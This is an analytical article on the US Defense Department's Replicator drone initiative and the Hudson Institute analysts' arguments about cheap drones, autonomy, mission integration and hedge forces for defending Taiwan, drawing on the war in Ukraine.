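# The Hudson Institute on the Replicator Initiative, Expendable Drones and the Lessons of Ukraine

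## The Replicator announcement of 2023 and Hudson's defense analysts

Replicator was a United States Department of Defense initiative to field thousands of inexpensive drones by August 2025. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced it on 28 August 2023 to counter the size of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Defense analysts at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, had called for greater American use of drones before Replicator existed. They welcomed its purpose but doubted parts of its method. Other Hudson writers study the war in Ukraine, which gave Hicks much of her evidence that cheap drones can help a smaller force hold off a larger one.

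### What Hicks announced

Hicks gave the speech at a conference of the National Defense Industrial Association. The military news site TWZ (2023) reported that the Pentagon would field "attritable autonomous systems" by the "multiple thousands", in several domains, within 18 to 24 months. In Pentagon usage, a domain is where forces operate: on land, in the air, in space, at sea or underwater. Attritable means cheap enough that a commander can accept losing the system in combat. Hicks called these systems "small, smart, cheap, and many", and contrasted them with the "large, exquisite, expensive, and few" ships and aircraft that the United States would keep using.

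Hicks began with China's biggest advantage, which she called mass: "more ships, more missiles, more people." She said American strategy has rarely won wars by matching an opponent ship for ship. Drones cost less than crewed ships and aircraft, put fewer people in danger, and take much less time to modify. The Pentagon would therefore use them to counter the PLA's mass with mass of its own that Chinese planners would find harder to predict and harder to hit. To deter China, Hicks wanted its leaders to weigh the risks of aggression every day and conclude that "today is not the day". TWZ noted that the deadline fell in the middle of the period when many forecasters expected China to move on Taiwan.

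The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains the military logic. A force that spreads its combat power over many cheap units loses less when any one of them is destroyed, and its enemy has more targets to find. The enemy may also have to fire an interceptor that costs far more than the drone it destroys.

In the August speech, Hicks named three commercial technologies that had helped Ukraine's defense: Starlink satellite internet, privately owned imaging satellites, and the Switchblade, a small drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target. She drew on the drone war more directly in September, when, according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), she asked an audience to imagine flocks of aircraft "building on what we've seen in Ukraine". She also described floating solar-powered sensor pods, ground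 vehicles that carry supplies or scout ahead of troops, and satellites launched scores at a time. The Congressional Research Service cites outside estimates that Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 low-cost drones a month to offset Russia's larger forces.

Ukraine showed that cheap drones can hurt a larger army across a land front, but Hicks needed them to work across an ocean, and it was doubtful from the start how far Ukraine's experience would apply to the Pacific. Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, which does much research for the Pentagon, told The Cipher Brief that building thousands of drones was not the most ambitious part of the plan. He thought it would be harder to keep them cheap while making them able to cross long distances, cope with high seas and face layered Chinese defenses, and harder still to work out how operators would use them. Eric Heginbotham of MIT argued that a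 drone cheap enough to buy in thousands will be small and have a short range, so it needs a launch site near the fighting. A drone with more range has to be bigger, and planners will want to add missions to it until it is no longer cheap. Shaan Shaikh of the Center for Strategic and International Studies offered Iran's Shahed-136 as a counterexample. It is cheap and has a reported range of 1,500 kilometers, though it is also loud and slow.

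Hicks also promised that Replicator would not be a "program of record", the Pentagon's term for an acquisition effort with its own formal place in the budget, and that she would ask for no new money in fiscal 2024. Senior leaders would instead push existing projects across the "valley of death", the gap between a working prototype and a weapon in service. The name also referred to this procedure, which Hicks wanted the department to replicate for whatever it needed next. In a 2026 history for Harvard's Belfer Center, she and Aaron Sherman describe Replicator as a "pathfinder" for scaling up quickly. The promise about money did not last long. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million of its fiscal 2023 funds to Replicator, secured another $200 million in the 2024 appropriations and requested $500 million for 2025.

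### Attritable, autonomous and other terms

The Pentagon did not set a price for "attritable", and the figures attached to the word range from $20,000 to $20 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) traces the term to a class of aircraft that the Air Force designed for routine reuse but built cheaply enough to risk. In 2020 the Air Force suggested $2 million to $20 million apiece. The Army applies the same word to its Launched Effects, small drones for which it requested about $501,000 each in its 2025 budget. Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University used a hypothetical price of $20,000 in The Cipher Brief. On purchase price alone, the $200 million for 2024 would buy 10,000 drones at Kallenborn's figure, about 400 at the Army's, and ten at the top of the Air Force's range. Whether Replicator could reach "multiple thousands" therefore depended on how "attritable"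 was defined.

In 2023 the House voted to cap the price of an attritable version of the Air Force's planned robot wingmen at $10 million, but the Air Force objected and the cap did not become law. A year later the House Armed Services Committee complained that the definition of "attritable" "remains ambiguous", and in July 2026 contributors to Small Wars Journal (2026) were still proposing a better one. The word also blurs the practical distinction between a scout drone that a commander hopes to get back, which is attritable, and a one-way attack drone that destroys itself on its target, which is better described as expendable. Yet the Pentagon included the Switchblade 600, a one-way attack drone, among Replicator's first purchases.

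Mass is military strength that comes from having many weapons and vehicles, such as a hundred drones with one small warhead each, rather than from the quality of each one, as with a lone stealth bomber. Mass can give an attacker an advantage through the cost-exchange ratio, which is what a defender spends to stop a weapon divided by what the attacker spent on it. If a defender uses a $1 million interceptor (an invented figure) against Kallenborn's $20,000 drone, the ratio is 50, and the defender will run out of money or interceptors first. The advantage disappears if the defender has a cheaper way to stop the drone. Heginbotham gave the example of electronic warfare, which includes jamming radio and navigation signals and had sometimes made cheap drones useless in Ukraine.

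Hicks wanted autonomy largely because of jamming. Autonomy is the degree to which a system can carry out a task without outside direction or support, so a drone boat that completes its patrol after losing its radio link has a good deal of it. Hicks said that Replicator's systems should keep working where communications are poor or absent. Choosing a target and attacking it without human control is a much more demanding kind of autonomy. Kallenborn observed that Ukraine had acknowledged it could field weapons that do this but had chosen not to, and he suspected that the Ukrainians did not trust machine vision enough. In the United States, Pentagon policy requires an extra review for weapons that pick their own targets, which would have taken time from a schedule of two years at most.

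A system of systems is a set of crewed and uncrewed units, sensors, weapons and software that together do a job none of them could do alone. One example is a drone that finds a ship, another that jams its radar, a missile battery ashore and the network that links them. At a 2022 Hudson Institute event, recorded in *China's Coercive Missile Strategy and the US Response*, a speaker explained that PLA theorists see war as a contest between such systems, in which the winner paralyzes the other side's command posts, networks and sensors.

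The same example contains a kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The first drone spots the ship, an officer confirms it is hostile, the battery receives the coordinates and fires, and a drone goes back to see whether the ship is sinking. If the enemy jams the link between drone and battery, the remaining steps fail, however many drones are in the air. TWZ expected this kind of networking to be Replicator's biggest challenge.

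### The Hudson analysts and their funding

Bryan Clark directs Hudson's Center for Defense Concepts and Technology. He served in submarines and then on the Navy's headquarters staff, according to his Hudson biography, and specializes in naval operations, electronic warfare and autonomous systems. Dan Patt, his usual co-author, is an aerospace engineer who ran a warehouse robotics company and was a deputy office director at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to his Hudson biography, he launched Mosaic Warfare at DARPA, an effort to replace a few large units with many small ones that commanders could recombine like tiles. In February 2020, Clark and Patt published a study of the idea with Harrison Schramm at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), where Clark had worked until 2019.

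That background gave them a rather different view of drones from Hicks's. In an interview with Federal News Network when the center opened, Clark said that warfare was moving away from attrition, or destroying as much of the enemy as possible, and toward influencing the enemy's decisions. Autonomous technology was spreading to everyone, so the United States could not count on keeping the technical lead it had during the Cold War. But it could combine uncrewed systems, artificial intelligence and well-trained people to present China with a picture too complicated to work out quickly, and that might be enough to deter an attack on Taiwan. Large numbers of systems help create such a picture but are not the goal. Clark also warned that technology companies used to large returns would not sell to the Pentagon for a 10 percent margin, so the department might have to pay more than it liked.

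Hudson's main writers on Ukraine are Can Kasapoğlu and Tsiporah Fried. Kasapoğlu, who holds a doctorate from the Turkish War College, works from open sources such as published imagery and follows the international arms market, according to his Hudson Institute biography. Fried, a visiting senior fellow, has advised the vice chairman of the French Joint Chiefs of Staff and, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's profile of her, has more than 15 years of experience in military strategy and the analysis of future warfare. Kasapoğlu starts from the battlefield, Fried from European defense planning, and Clark and Patt from what American forces would need against China.

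The Hudson Institute's *2024 Annual Report* lists the arms manufacturers Boeing, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman among donors of $50,000 or more. Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the military, and Epirus, which makes microwave weapons against drones, each gave between $20,000 and $49,999. Corporations of all kinds supplied about $4.9 million, or 15 percent of Hudson's $32.9 million revenue, and government supplied 1 percent. The donor list does not include AeroVironment or Anduril, two companies whose drones the Pentagon chose for Replicator.

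The personal ties are closer than one would guess from these sums. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, joined Hudson's board of trustees in 2024. Patt advises STR, a defense technology company, on strategy. When Hudson opened Clark's center, its board of advisers included Christian Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, according to Hudson's *Hudson Launches New Center for Defense Concepts and Technology*. Clark told Federal News Network that the advisers were helping to set the research agenda. These ties don't make the analysts' arguments wrong, and the donors' interests conflict, because the four big contractors depend largely on sales of the expensive platforms that Clark and Patt want to rely on less. But Palantir and Anduril sell commercial software and autonomous systems, so readers should know about the ties when Hudson's analysts recommend more of both.

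### Clark's case for drone swarms

Clark argued for drones in quantity half a year before Hicks did. His Defense One article, *We Don't Have the Missiles to Stop China. Time For Drone Swarms* (2023), came out in early February, and by 10 February another article on the site, *China Gears Up To Shoot Down US Drones* (2023), was citing its argument.

Clark began with the shortage of precision missiles. The war in Ukraine had shown again that they are expensive and slow to build, and the usual response in Washington was to call for more spending on them. Clark thought this "a failure of both analysis and imagination". He argued that decades of policy had left an industry that could replace missiles only at a peacetime rate, and that extra money would not quickly produce the rocket fuel, explosives, microelectronics and skilled technicians it lacked. Raising output of the key missiles would take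 two years or more, and Chinese leaders were unlikely to wait that long if they decided to use force. He gave no stock or production figures for any particular missile, so the two-year estimate is his judgment about the industry as a whole.

Clark wanted drones to do two jobs in the meantime. The first was to help existing American missiles. Drones flying with a salvo could jam or confuse air defenses, or guide the missiles to the points where they would do the most damage. To illustrate Clark's reasoning with invented numbers, suppose that defenders shoot down three missiles in four, so that ten hits require forty missiles. If decoys and jammers cut the losses to one in two, the same ten hits require only twenty, and the stockpile lasts twice as long. Russia was attempting something similar, sending waves of cheap drones at Ukrainian air defenses together with a few Kinzhal hypersonic missiles.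 Clark named two such American projects, the Air Force's Skyborg and the Army's Air-Launched Effects, and believed that the Pentagon could field such drones in the time it takes to open a new missile production line.

The drones' other job was to replace the missile altogether. Ukraine, Russia, Israel and Iran had all used long-endurance drones against bases, infrastructure or ships, and the drones got past air defenses because they were slow, numerous and hard to see on radar. In Clark's view, commercial software that could plan a raid and coordinate drones with missiles did more to make this possible than the aircraft themselves. Using commercial parts might also allow civilian factories to join a wartime mobilization.

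The article better supports the first job, in which drones only have to improve the odds for weapons that already have the range. Even there, Clark reported what the Russians hoped to gain from mixed salvos, not how often they gained it. Strikes by drones alone face the problem of distance that Mitre and Heginbotham later raised, which Clark did not address. Some evidence from elsewhere supported him. The Defense One piece of 10 February also reported an Air Force simulation of a war in the Taiwan Strait in which, according to RAND's David Ochmanek, networked swarms broke through China's defenses and secured an American victory. The same piece said Clark saw drones as the "only means" of filling the missile gap, but he had written more cautiously that they "could represent the fastest route" to a more lethal force.

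Hicks and Clark both favored cheap drones, but for different reasons. Hicks was responding to how much China had, and set a target in thousands. Clark expected the United States to run short of missiles soon and asked which drones would make the remaining ones more effective, which could not be determined by setting a total number of drones.

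## 2023: the argument that adaptability matters more than numbers

On 19 October 2023, less than two months after Hicks's speech, Clark, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security and William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute testified to a House Armed Services subcommittee on whether Replicator could work. In his written statement, Clark (2023) argued that industry could not build thousands of useful drones in two years. Even if it could, he did not expect numbers alone to give the United States an edge over the PLA. He thought the Pentagon would gain more by combining drones with its existing forces in ways that Chinese planners could not predict.

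### Production and mass

Clark saw "little evidence" that the Pentagon and its suppliers could field thousands of "operationally-relevant" systems on Hicks's schedule. The Pentagon had bought so few drones that manufacturers had little reason to expand, and companies that built factories anyway had lost money or left the business. *Can It Work?* (2024), the transcript of the House Armed Services Committee hearing, shows that he was thinking of systems larger than a hobby quadcopter and closer to Turkey's TB2 armed drone. Asked whether industry was ready, he answered "not yet" and said companies needed to see Pentagon money first. He based his forecast on his reading of the market and offered no production figures.

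Clark considered production the smaller problem. China would be fighting close to home, has no global commitments to meet, and can concentrate on American forces. He argued that the PLA can therefore field targets for less than the United States spends to hit them. The cost of a hit is the price of a shot divided by its chance of getting through. If a missile costs $1 million and one in four gets through (both figures are hypothetical), each hit costs $4 million on average, and the PLA comes out ahead whenever the target cost less than that.

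As evidence, Clark cited *Campaigning to Dissuade*, a study he and Patt had published earlier in 2023. In its summary, they write that "no realistic quantity of forces" would give the United States "assured overmatch" in the Western Pacific. They point to China's industry, its location and its short list of opponents, but they put no price on a target or a successful shot. Their conclusion is also narrower than the one Clark gave Congress, because the United States might stop an invasion of Taiwan without overmatch, or clear superiority. Clark and Patt were also criticizing plans to grow "today's munition stocks and force structure", whereas Hicks wanted to add much cheaper weapons. A $50,000 drone that gets through only one time in twenty costs $1 million per hit, a quarter of the figure for the imaginary missile. Clark's claim is plausible for the force of 2023, but he did not show that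 it would hold for a force with thousands of cheap drones.

Clark's view of numbers also seems to clash with an op-ed on the Hudson Institute website, in which he and Patt reported "general agreement" that building thousands of drones "makes sense". The study behind both texts, *Unalone and Unafraid*, removes most of the contradiction. In it, Patt and Clark argue that adaptability itself "depends on scale", because a small fleet cannot work on several missions at once or keep going through a long war. They wanted large numbers too, provided the drones were of different kinds and could work together. When Clark told Congress that Replicator should pursue "adaptability, not mass", he overstated his distance from Hicks, who had also asked for forces that were hard to predict. The larger difference was that Clark wanted to start from a commander's problem instead of a target number.

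### Why variety would help

System destruction warfare, the PLA's plan to paralyze an opponent's system of systems, depends on predicting how American forces will combine and where they are weak. Clark worried that the Pentagon was making such predictions easier by treating drones as extensions of crewed ships and aircraft. A drone that extends a fighter's reach has to go where the fighter goes and follow the same doctrine. If drones operated independently within a force, commanders could assemble more kinds of effects chains, Hudson's broader term for kill chains that can end in a strike, jamming or deception.

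In written answers after the hearing, Clark gave the example of an invasion fleet crossing to Taiwan. The Chinese navy could sweep underwater drones as it sweeps mines and stop drone boats with guns, and small aerial drones would do little damage to a large troop transport. But if the drones were used together, the fleet would have to run several defenses at once. This would slow it down, and its radars would reveal its position to American and allied anti-ship missiles. The example is persuasive about the value of variety, but the tactic would require many drones of each kind.

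Clark presented Australia as a better model. Its defense department, which Hudson was then helping with its drone plans, had less money, so it concentrated on fairly mature technology and nearby threats. It also looked for ways to create new problems for an enemy, while the Pentagon tended to look for gaps to fill.

### The limits of autonomy

Clark thought calling drones "autonomous" was an overstatement, since they depend on other units for everything from navigation to supplies. He believed the Pentagon lost years trying to engineer this dependence away. To explain why, he drew a chart with one axis for complexity, measured by how many things a machine has to control, and another for how long it must work without help. A land mine responds only to contact and can lie in the ground for about 50 years. A torpedo that attacks a submarine without further instructions has much more to control,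 but only for the length of its run.

No available machine can do something complicated for a long time, but Clark thought several prominent Pentagon programs required it. The Air Force wanted a robot wingman that could penetrate enemy defenses and strike independently. The Navy wanted the Large Unmanned Surface Vessel (LUSV) to serve as an uncrewed missile ship.

The longer a machine stays out, the more likely it is to break down or meet a situation its designers did not foresee. Suppose a ship has a 1 percent chance each day of running into something it cannot handle alone. Its chance of getting through 90 days is only about 40 percent. If a more complicated mission raises the daily risk to 3 percent, that chance falls to about 6 percent. These figures are invented. Clark's chart has no numbers except the land mine's, so it shows the tradeoff but not where the limit lies.

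Clark proposed making the missions easier. The robot wingman could jam enemy radars and leave the bombing to others. The LUSV could carry a crew most of the time and sail without one for short periods. He did not discuss the cost of accommodating a crew. A ship that sometimes carries people needs cabins, life support and protection, and Clark had listed savings on life support and protection among the reasons drones can be cheap.

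### What became of the LUSV and driverless cars

The LUSV was also the main cautionary example in the Hudson Institute op-ed. Clark and Patt wrote that each ship would cost nearly $300 million, a third of the price of the Navy's new frigate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Navy had in mind a vessel of 1,000 to 2,000 tons with 16 to 32 missile tubes. That works out to roughly $9 million to $19 million per tube, excluding missiles. The $200 million that Congress appropriated for Replicator in fiscal 2024 was less than the price of one ship. Clark and Patt noted that the Navy had already scaled back other programs. It had given up on months-long patrols for its Orca underwater drone and assigned it shorter minelaying trips.

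The Navy dropped the LUSV in 2025. Admiral Daryl Caudle, who was about to become the service's top officer, told senators that the ship's capabilities had made it "mission-restricted and unaffordable", The Cipher Brief reported. NAVSEA, the Navy's shipbuilding command, folded the program and a medium-sized counterpart into a new one, the Modular Attack Surface Craft. The new program lasted about seven months, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Navy Cancels and Reboots its $2.1 Billion Drone Boat Rapid Procurement Program*. Rebecca Gassler, who runs the Navy's purchases of robotic systems, said in Senate testimony that company investment and the technology had advanced enough for the Navy to stop paying for prototypes and choose among competing vessels on the market.

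Clark and Patt were right about the cost, and the marketplace starts with what industry can already supply, as they advised. Caudle's objection to a "single-mission vessel", that it would do too little for the price, fits their argument less well. They believed that a drone stays cheap by doing only a few things, and that the Navy had asked too much of an uncrewed ship.

Clark's evidence from driverless cars was weaker. He wrote that such cars could make only short trips in well-mapped places and could not run for long without human help, "as recent accidents suggest". The article he cited for the accidents concerned driver-assistance technology, which leaves a person in charge of the car. He also listed companies that had tried to build a universal self-driving vehicle and had failed or been sold. One of them, Zoox, which Amazon bought in 2020, opened a driverless taxi service in Las Vegas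 in 2025. By then Alphabet's Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, and later that year it began carrying them on freeways. But General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024.

Waymo's success partly supports Clark, since the company began in small, carefully mapped areas and then expanded. But Clark expected driverless cars to grow out of simpler products such as hands-free highway driving, and Waymo removed the driver without starting from those products. His general rule that a machine does best when its task is narrow has held up better than his estimate of how soon the tasks could widen. Waymo's success doesn't show what a ship can do alone for months, with no depot to return to and an enemy trying to sink it.

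### Robots in a warehouse

Clark took his alternative from the way companies automate warehouses. A company can try to build a robot that replaces a worker by going to a shelf, recognizing an item and picking it up. Or it can buy simple robotic carts that go where a central computer sends them and bring the shelves to a worker, who does the picking because it is easy for people and hard for machines. Clark's example of the first approach was Fetch, a robot introduced in 2014 that combined a mobile base with an arm. By 2023 it had not found a commercial use, although simpler mobile bases had.

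Costs also rise more slowly with production when a company uses carts, because they make each existing worker more productive. A company that relies on humanlike robots must buy another robot for each additional worker's output, so its costs rise in step with production. Clark believed the Pentagon was in effect building humanlike robots when it asked for the LUSV and the robot wingman to match the speed, endurance and survivability of crewed ships and aircraft. He wanted it to buy simple drones and change its tactics to suit them.

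The warehouse comparison is useful for deciding which tasks to automate, but a warehouse's central computer doesn't face enemy jamming. Clark's simple drones would rely heavily on machine-to-machine communication, and he noted that the PLA had built electronic warfare systems to attack American networks. Losing that communication impairs a drone more when it is less autonomous. Clark argued that variety would protect against this, because commanders could switch to another chain if the PLA broke one.

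### Mission integration and the submarine hunt

Clark and Patt call this bottom-up method mission integration. The Pentagon usually predicts what it will need in a future war, writes requirements and then develops a system to meet them. Under mission integration, it would start with a problem a commander has now and look for a combination of existing systems, perhaps slightly modified, that could solve it.

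Clark illustrated the method with a hunt for an enemy submarine. A listening device on the seabed detects the submarine. A large MQ-9B drone then drops floating sonars called sonobuoys to track it, and a drone boat follows the submarine with a towed sonar. The crew of a P-8A patrol aircraft directs the operation and can attack with a torpedo. The table applies Clark's six functions to this case.

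| Function | What happens | In the submarine hunt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification | A commander describes an urgent problem | Enemy submarines are crossing an area that the Navy wants to deny them |
| 2. Candidate solutions | Analysts compare combinations of systems in simulations | They test different mixes of seabed sensors, sonobuoys, boats and aircraft |
| 3. Priorities and funding | An office pays for the most promising combination | It finds money for a missing part, such as a new towed sonar |
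| 4. Prototypes and experiments | Military units try out the whole combination, with stand-ins where necessary | A civilian vessel could take the place of the drone boat |
| 5. Digital integration | Programmers connect the systems that proved useful | The seabed sensor's report reaches the drone that drops the sonobuoys |
| 6. Implementation | Operators judge the result in the field, and the Pentagon buys what is missing | The fleet hunts with the new combination and asks for changes |

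Clark expected the six activities to overlap and inform one another. He thought the Pentagon already did most of them in some form, but largely lacked the third for drones, because nobody had both the money and the authority to bring new systems into the force across all the services.

The submarine case also shows how variety multiplies the number of possible chains. Clark's diagram contains three ways to detect the submarine and two ways each to track it, trail it, attack it and command the hunt. If every unit could exchange data with every other, these would form 48 chains (3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2). An enemy who destroyed the seabed sensors would still face 32. Buying more sonobuoys would let the Navy watch more of the sea but would not add any chains.

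Making all those connections would be expensive. Clark pointed out that Apple has to support about a dozen versions of the iPhone, while the Pentagon has tens of thousands of existing systems that it might need to connect to hundreds of new drones. He proposed connecting only the combinations that had proved useful, through software interfaces that the government would own. That would save a great deal of work but leave commanders with far fewer chains than the multiplication would give, and the PLA could study those few. Clark did not say how many connections would be enough to keep Chinese planners uncertain.

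Clark ended with four recommendations. The Pentagon should make Replicator a permanent process for carrying out the six functions. The Pentagon and Congress should fund the three offices that would share the work, an arrangement he took from the Senate's draft defense bill. Two of those offices should get program managers who could sign contracts and move money. The third, the Chief Digital and AI Office, should get more software managers to look after the interfaces. In *Unalone and Unafraid*, Patt and Clark had preferred a new Innovation Office with its own budget, so the advice to Congress was a compromise with a bill already under debate. The recommendations also did little about the weakness in production that Clark had begun with, because they included no purchase commitments that might have persuaded a company to build a drone factory.

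### Scharre and Greenwalt

The other two witnesses were more favorable to fielding large numbers of drones. Scharre (2023), in *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change*, called large numbers of cheap drones necessary to win a war with China. He argued that for decades the United States had paid more for each ship and aircraft and so bought fewer of them. In discussing Ukraine, Clark credited the way Ukrainians organized and timed their drone operations, while Scharre emphasized how cheaply they could replace the drones they lost. Scharre also noted that Russia's Orlan-10 costs about $100,000, too little for Ukrainian defenders to use a scarce missile on it. Clark doubted that the United States could get such a favorable exchange against China.

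Greenwalt (2023), in *DOD's Replicator Program*, likewise expected thousands of drones to overwhelm defenses that could cope with dozens of missiles. He saw the Pentagon's own procedures as the danger. At the hearing, Scharre said that a major program takes an average of 11 years to produce its first usable equipment, and Greenwalt added almost eight years for the decision and funding that come before the program starts. Greenwalt had written a report on this slowness with Patt, Clark's co-author, but his remedy was more drastic than Clark's, which relied on three Pentagon offices to cooperate. He predicted that Replicator would fail unless the Pentagon ran it outside the normal rules for buying and budgeting, using faster ways to sign contracts and move money that Congress had already authorized.

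The witnesses disagreed most directly about where the money should come from. Mike Gallagher, the subcommittee's chairman, feared that the Pentagon would pay for drones by cutting missiles. Clark at first agreed that it should not, but later in the hearing he said it might be worth giving up "three or four or five or six additional missiles" to get the drones started. Scharre wanted to take the money from ground forces and older short-range aircraft, and Greenwalt insisted that it not come from munitions. Clark's proposal was too small to settle the matter, since six missiles at an assumed $3 million each would free $18 million, less than a tenth of the $200 million appropriation.

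In written answers published by the House Armed Services Committee, Clark said the Pentagon could test thousands of drones within two years if it did much of the work in simulation and used live trials to check the simulations. Greenwalt answered the same question, "Plain and simple the answer is no," but he meant the kind of testing the Pentagon was used to, and he too recommended simulation. Asked about the Army's and Marine Corps' small reconnaissance drones, Clark thought they could help against an invasion by provoking Chinese forces into revealing their radars. Scharre thought the drones' short range would limit their use in the Western Pacific and advised Taiwan to prioritize mines and anti-ship missiles.

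Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked the witnesses what proof of success they would want to see within a year. None named a quantity of drones. Greenwalt wanted troops to have the equipment and already be suggesting improvements to it. Scharre wanted those troops in close contact with the developers, and Clark wanted the Pentagon to try out prototypes much more often than once or twice a year.

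## 2024 to 2026: drone forces for Taiwan, Replicator's results and its successor

In March 2024, Clark and Patt applied their general advice about drones to a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. They proposed that the Pentagon build hedge forces, which are specialized, largely uncrewed forces for a single dangerous scenario, starting with this one. Hudson Institute's *Hedging Bets* (2024) concluded that such a force could reduce American losses and make an invasion riskier for China. Clark and Patt argued for it in op-eds that spring, shortly before the first Replicator drones reached American troops.

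### A mobile minefield

The hedge force would meet the invasion close to Taiwan's coast. Clark and Patt compared it to a minefield that can move. Its short-range drones would attack troop transports and warships from the air, the surface and underwater inside narrow "kill boxes". They suggested the Switchblade and two similar drones, the Altius 700 and the A2LE, for the air. They proposed boats such as the American-made Saronic Cutlass or Ukraine's Magura V5 for the surface. An underwater vehicle called the Speartooth could carry a torpedo's worth of explosives beneath a ship's hull.

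Clark and Patt expected the drones to damage more ships than they sank. Damaged ships would slow the landing, and their escorts would have to switch on their defenses, which would help American forces 500 miles or more away to find targets for their missiles. To see why delay matters, suppose those forces can fire a salvo every six hours. A fleet that needs 12 hours to cross and unload faces about two salvos, and one that needs 24 hours faces about four. (The numbers are invented.)

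Clark and Patt thought the technology already existed because the drones would only have to recognize large, slow ships in a small area. This fits Clark's 2023 rule that machines do best at narrow tasks. But Clark and Patt also wanted the drones to find and attack ships with no human involvement beyond programming the rules of engagement. The op-ed does not discuss the extra review that such weapons need.

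The op-eds also don't explain where the drones would be kept. Because of their short range, they must be near Taiwan before the fighting starts, and Clark and Patt thought the invasion might come with very little notice. Someone would have to store, launch and replace the drones within reach of China's missiles.

Hudson's main evidence came from the Black Sea, but its accounts of the losses there were inconsistent. Clark and Patt wrote that drone boats had sunk more than half a dozen Russian ships. In another op-ed, *A New Strategic Concept Could Be Useful in the US Military’s Defense*, Pompeo and Clark credited Ukraine's drones with sinking half of the Black Sea Fleet, which would be a much larger number because the fleet had far more than a dozen ships. Ukraine also used missiles, including against the fleet's flagship, and did the damage over two years, whereas a hedge force might have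 only a few days.

Patt and Clark estimated in *Use "Hedge Forces" to Break the Pentagon's Force-Structure Death Spiral* that buying and owning the force would cost about as much as two of the Navy's planned DDG(X) destroyers or one planned SSN(X) submarine. The Navy has built neither, so the comparison doesn't give a firm price. Its current destroyers cost more than $2 billion each, which suggests the force would cost at least $4 billion, or four times Replicator's two-year budget. The op-eds do not estimate how many Chinese ships the force would stop or how long it would delay a landing.

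### What the rest of the military would gain

Patt and Clark cared at least as much about what the hedge force would do for the rest of the military. They argued that the Pentagon had made its ships and aircraft more sophisticated so that they could survive near China. Each generation cost more to crew, operate and maintain, and the Pentagon was now retiring more ships and aircraft than it bought. As a result, said Clark and Mike Pompeo, the former secretary of state and then a Hudson fellow, the Navy and Marine Corps had too few amphibious ships available to help Turkey after its 2023 earthquake. Destroyers designed to stop supersonic missiles were also wearing out in the Red Sea, protecting merchant ships from Houthi drones because the Navy had no frigates for the job.

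With a hedge force in place, the Pentagon could slow its purchases of new crewed ships and aircraft and keep more of the troops, amphibious ships and older aircraft that it needs elsewhere. This is the weakest step in the argument. Clark and Patt's plan relies on long-range missiles to finish off many of the ships that the drones have slowed or exposed, so the Pentagon would still need the missiles and the submarines, bombers and ships that fire them. It could cut back safely only if the drones greatly reduced the number of missiles required, and the op-eds give no estimate of that reduction.

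The main objection to specialized forces is that they are hard to use elsewhere. Pompeo and Clark acknowledged that officials avoid them because standard units can move between regions and share training and equipment. But the two argued that preparing for Taiwan was already turning the whole military into a "one-trick pony", and that it would be better to specialize a small part of it and leave the rest free for other work.

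That is a good answer for one hedge force. But Patt and Clark also suggested forces to counter Russian submarines off the East Coast and missile and drone attacks in the Middle East, and each would need its own equipment and upkeep. Pompeo and Clark thought China was more likely to blockade Taiwan than to invade it. They used this to argue for keeping a large general fleet, but a minefield of drones built to stop a landing would do little against a blockade.

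The proposal is also in some tension with the case for adaptability that Clark made to Congress in 2023, because a force built for kill boxes off a known coast gives Chinese planners something definite to study. Clark and Patt answered that the existing plan, to push ships and aircraft forward and fire missiles at the fleet, was even more predictable.

They and their colleagues applied the idea to the design of whole services. Clark argued that the Navy should use hedge forces for a few of its most demanding scenarios so that those scenarios would no longer determine the shape of the fleet. In 2025 and 2026, *Airpower for the Post-Dominance World*, by Clark and Patt, and *Flipping the Script*, by Walton and Patt, proposed redesigns of the Air Force based on the same premise, that the United States can no longer count on dominance.

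The hedge force also changed how Hudson presented Replicator. In October 2023 Clark had warned Congress against Replicator's emphasis on numbers. Five months later, Hudson's announcement for *Integrating Uncrewed Systems to Hedge against Aggression* (2024), an event with the president of the drone maker General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, described Replicator as a pursuit of hedge forces. Admiral Sam Paparo, who was about to take command of American forces in the Pacific, had proposed something similar, a "hellscape" of drones in the Taiwan Strait. Pompeo and Clark thought the Pentagon could field a hedge force within a year by expanding work that the Pacific Fleet and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) had already begun. DIU, which brings commercial technology into the military, was coordinating Replicator.

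### What Replicator bought

Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023. Hicks and Sherman write in *Move Fast and Scale* that choosing systems normally takes one to two years, and that Replicator took about three months because offices that usually wait for one another's memos made decisions together on secure calls. The Pentagon announced part of the list in May 2024, and the first deliveries followed within weeks.

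The Pentagon announced a second group of systems that November, including small drones for Army and Marine companies, cheap long-range strike weapons, and software that lets different kinds of drones communicate and work together under jamming. Hicks made the services find their own money for everything except the software. The additions included the Air Force's Enterprise Test Vehicle, a modular aircraft that Anduril, Leidos Dynetics, Zone 5 Technologies and Integrated Solutions for Systems were developing. The Pentagon considered more than 500 companies for the two groups and gave contracts to more than 30, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defense industry.

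Replicator 1, as the Pentagon came to call the drone purchases, was to cost about $1 billion over two years. Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. At the 2023 hearing, Mike Gallagher had feared that the Pentagon would take the money from missiles. According to Hicks and Sherman, Hicks assured him that she would not, and the Pentagon offered money from accounts that were being spent too slowly. Senate appropriators canceled that funding and put it into the drones, so nobody had to test Clark's suggestion that a few missiles might be worth giving up. Because the Pentagon kept most of the list of drones secret, outsiders cannot calculate what it paid for each one.

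In September 2024 the Pentagon announced that the second round of Replicator, Replicator 2, would buy defenses against cheap drones, again within 18 to 24 months. Lloyd Austin, then the defense secretary, was worried about such drones attacking American forces in the Middle East and flying over bases in the United States. Replicator 2 was supposed to stop others from turning the cost-exchange ratio against the United States, as Replicator 1 was supposed to turn it against China. In August 2025 Pete Hegseth, Austin's successor, moved Replicator 2's resources to a new counter-drone task force, JIATF 401, which announced its first purchase under the Replicator 2 name in January 2026.

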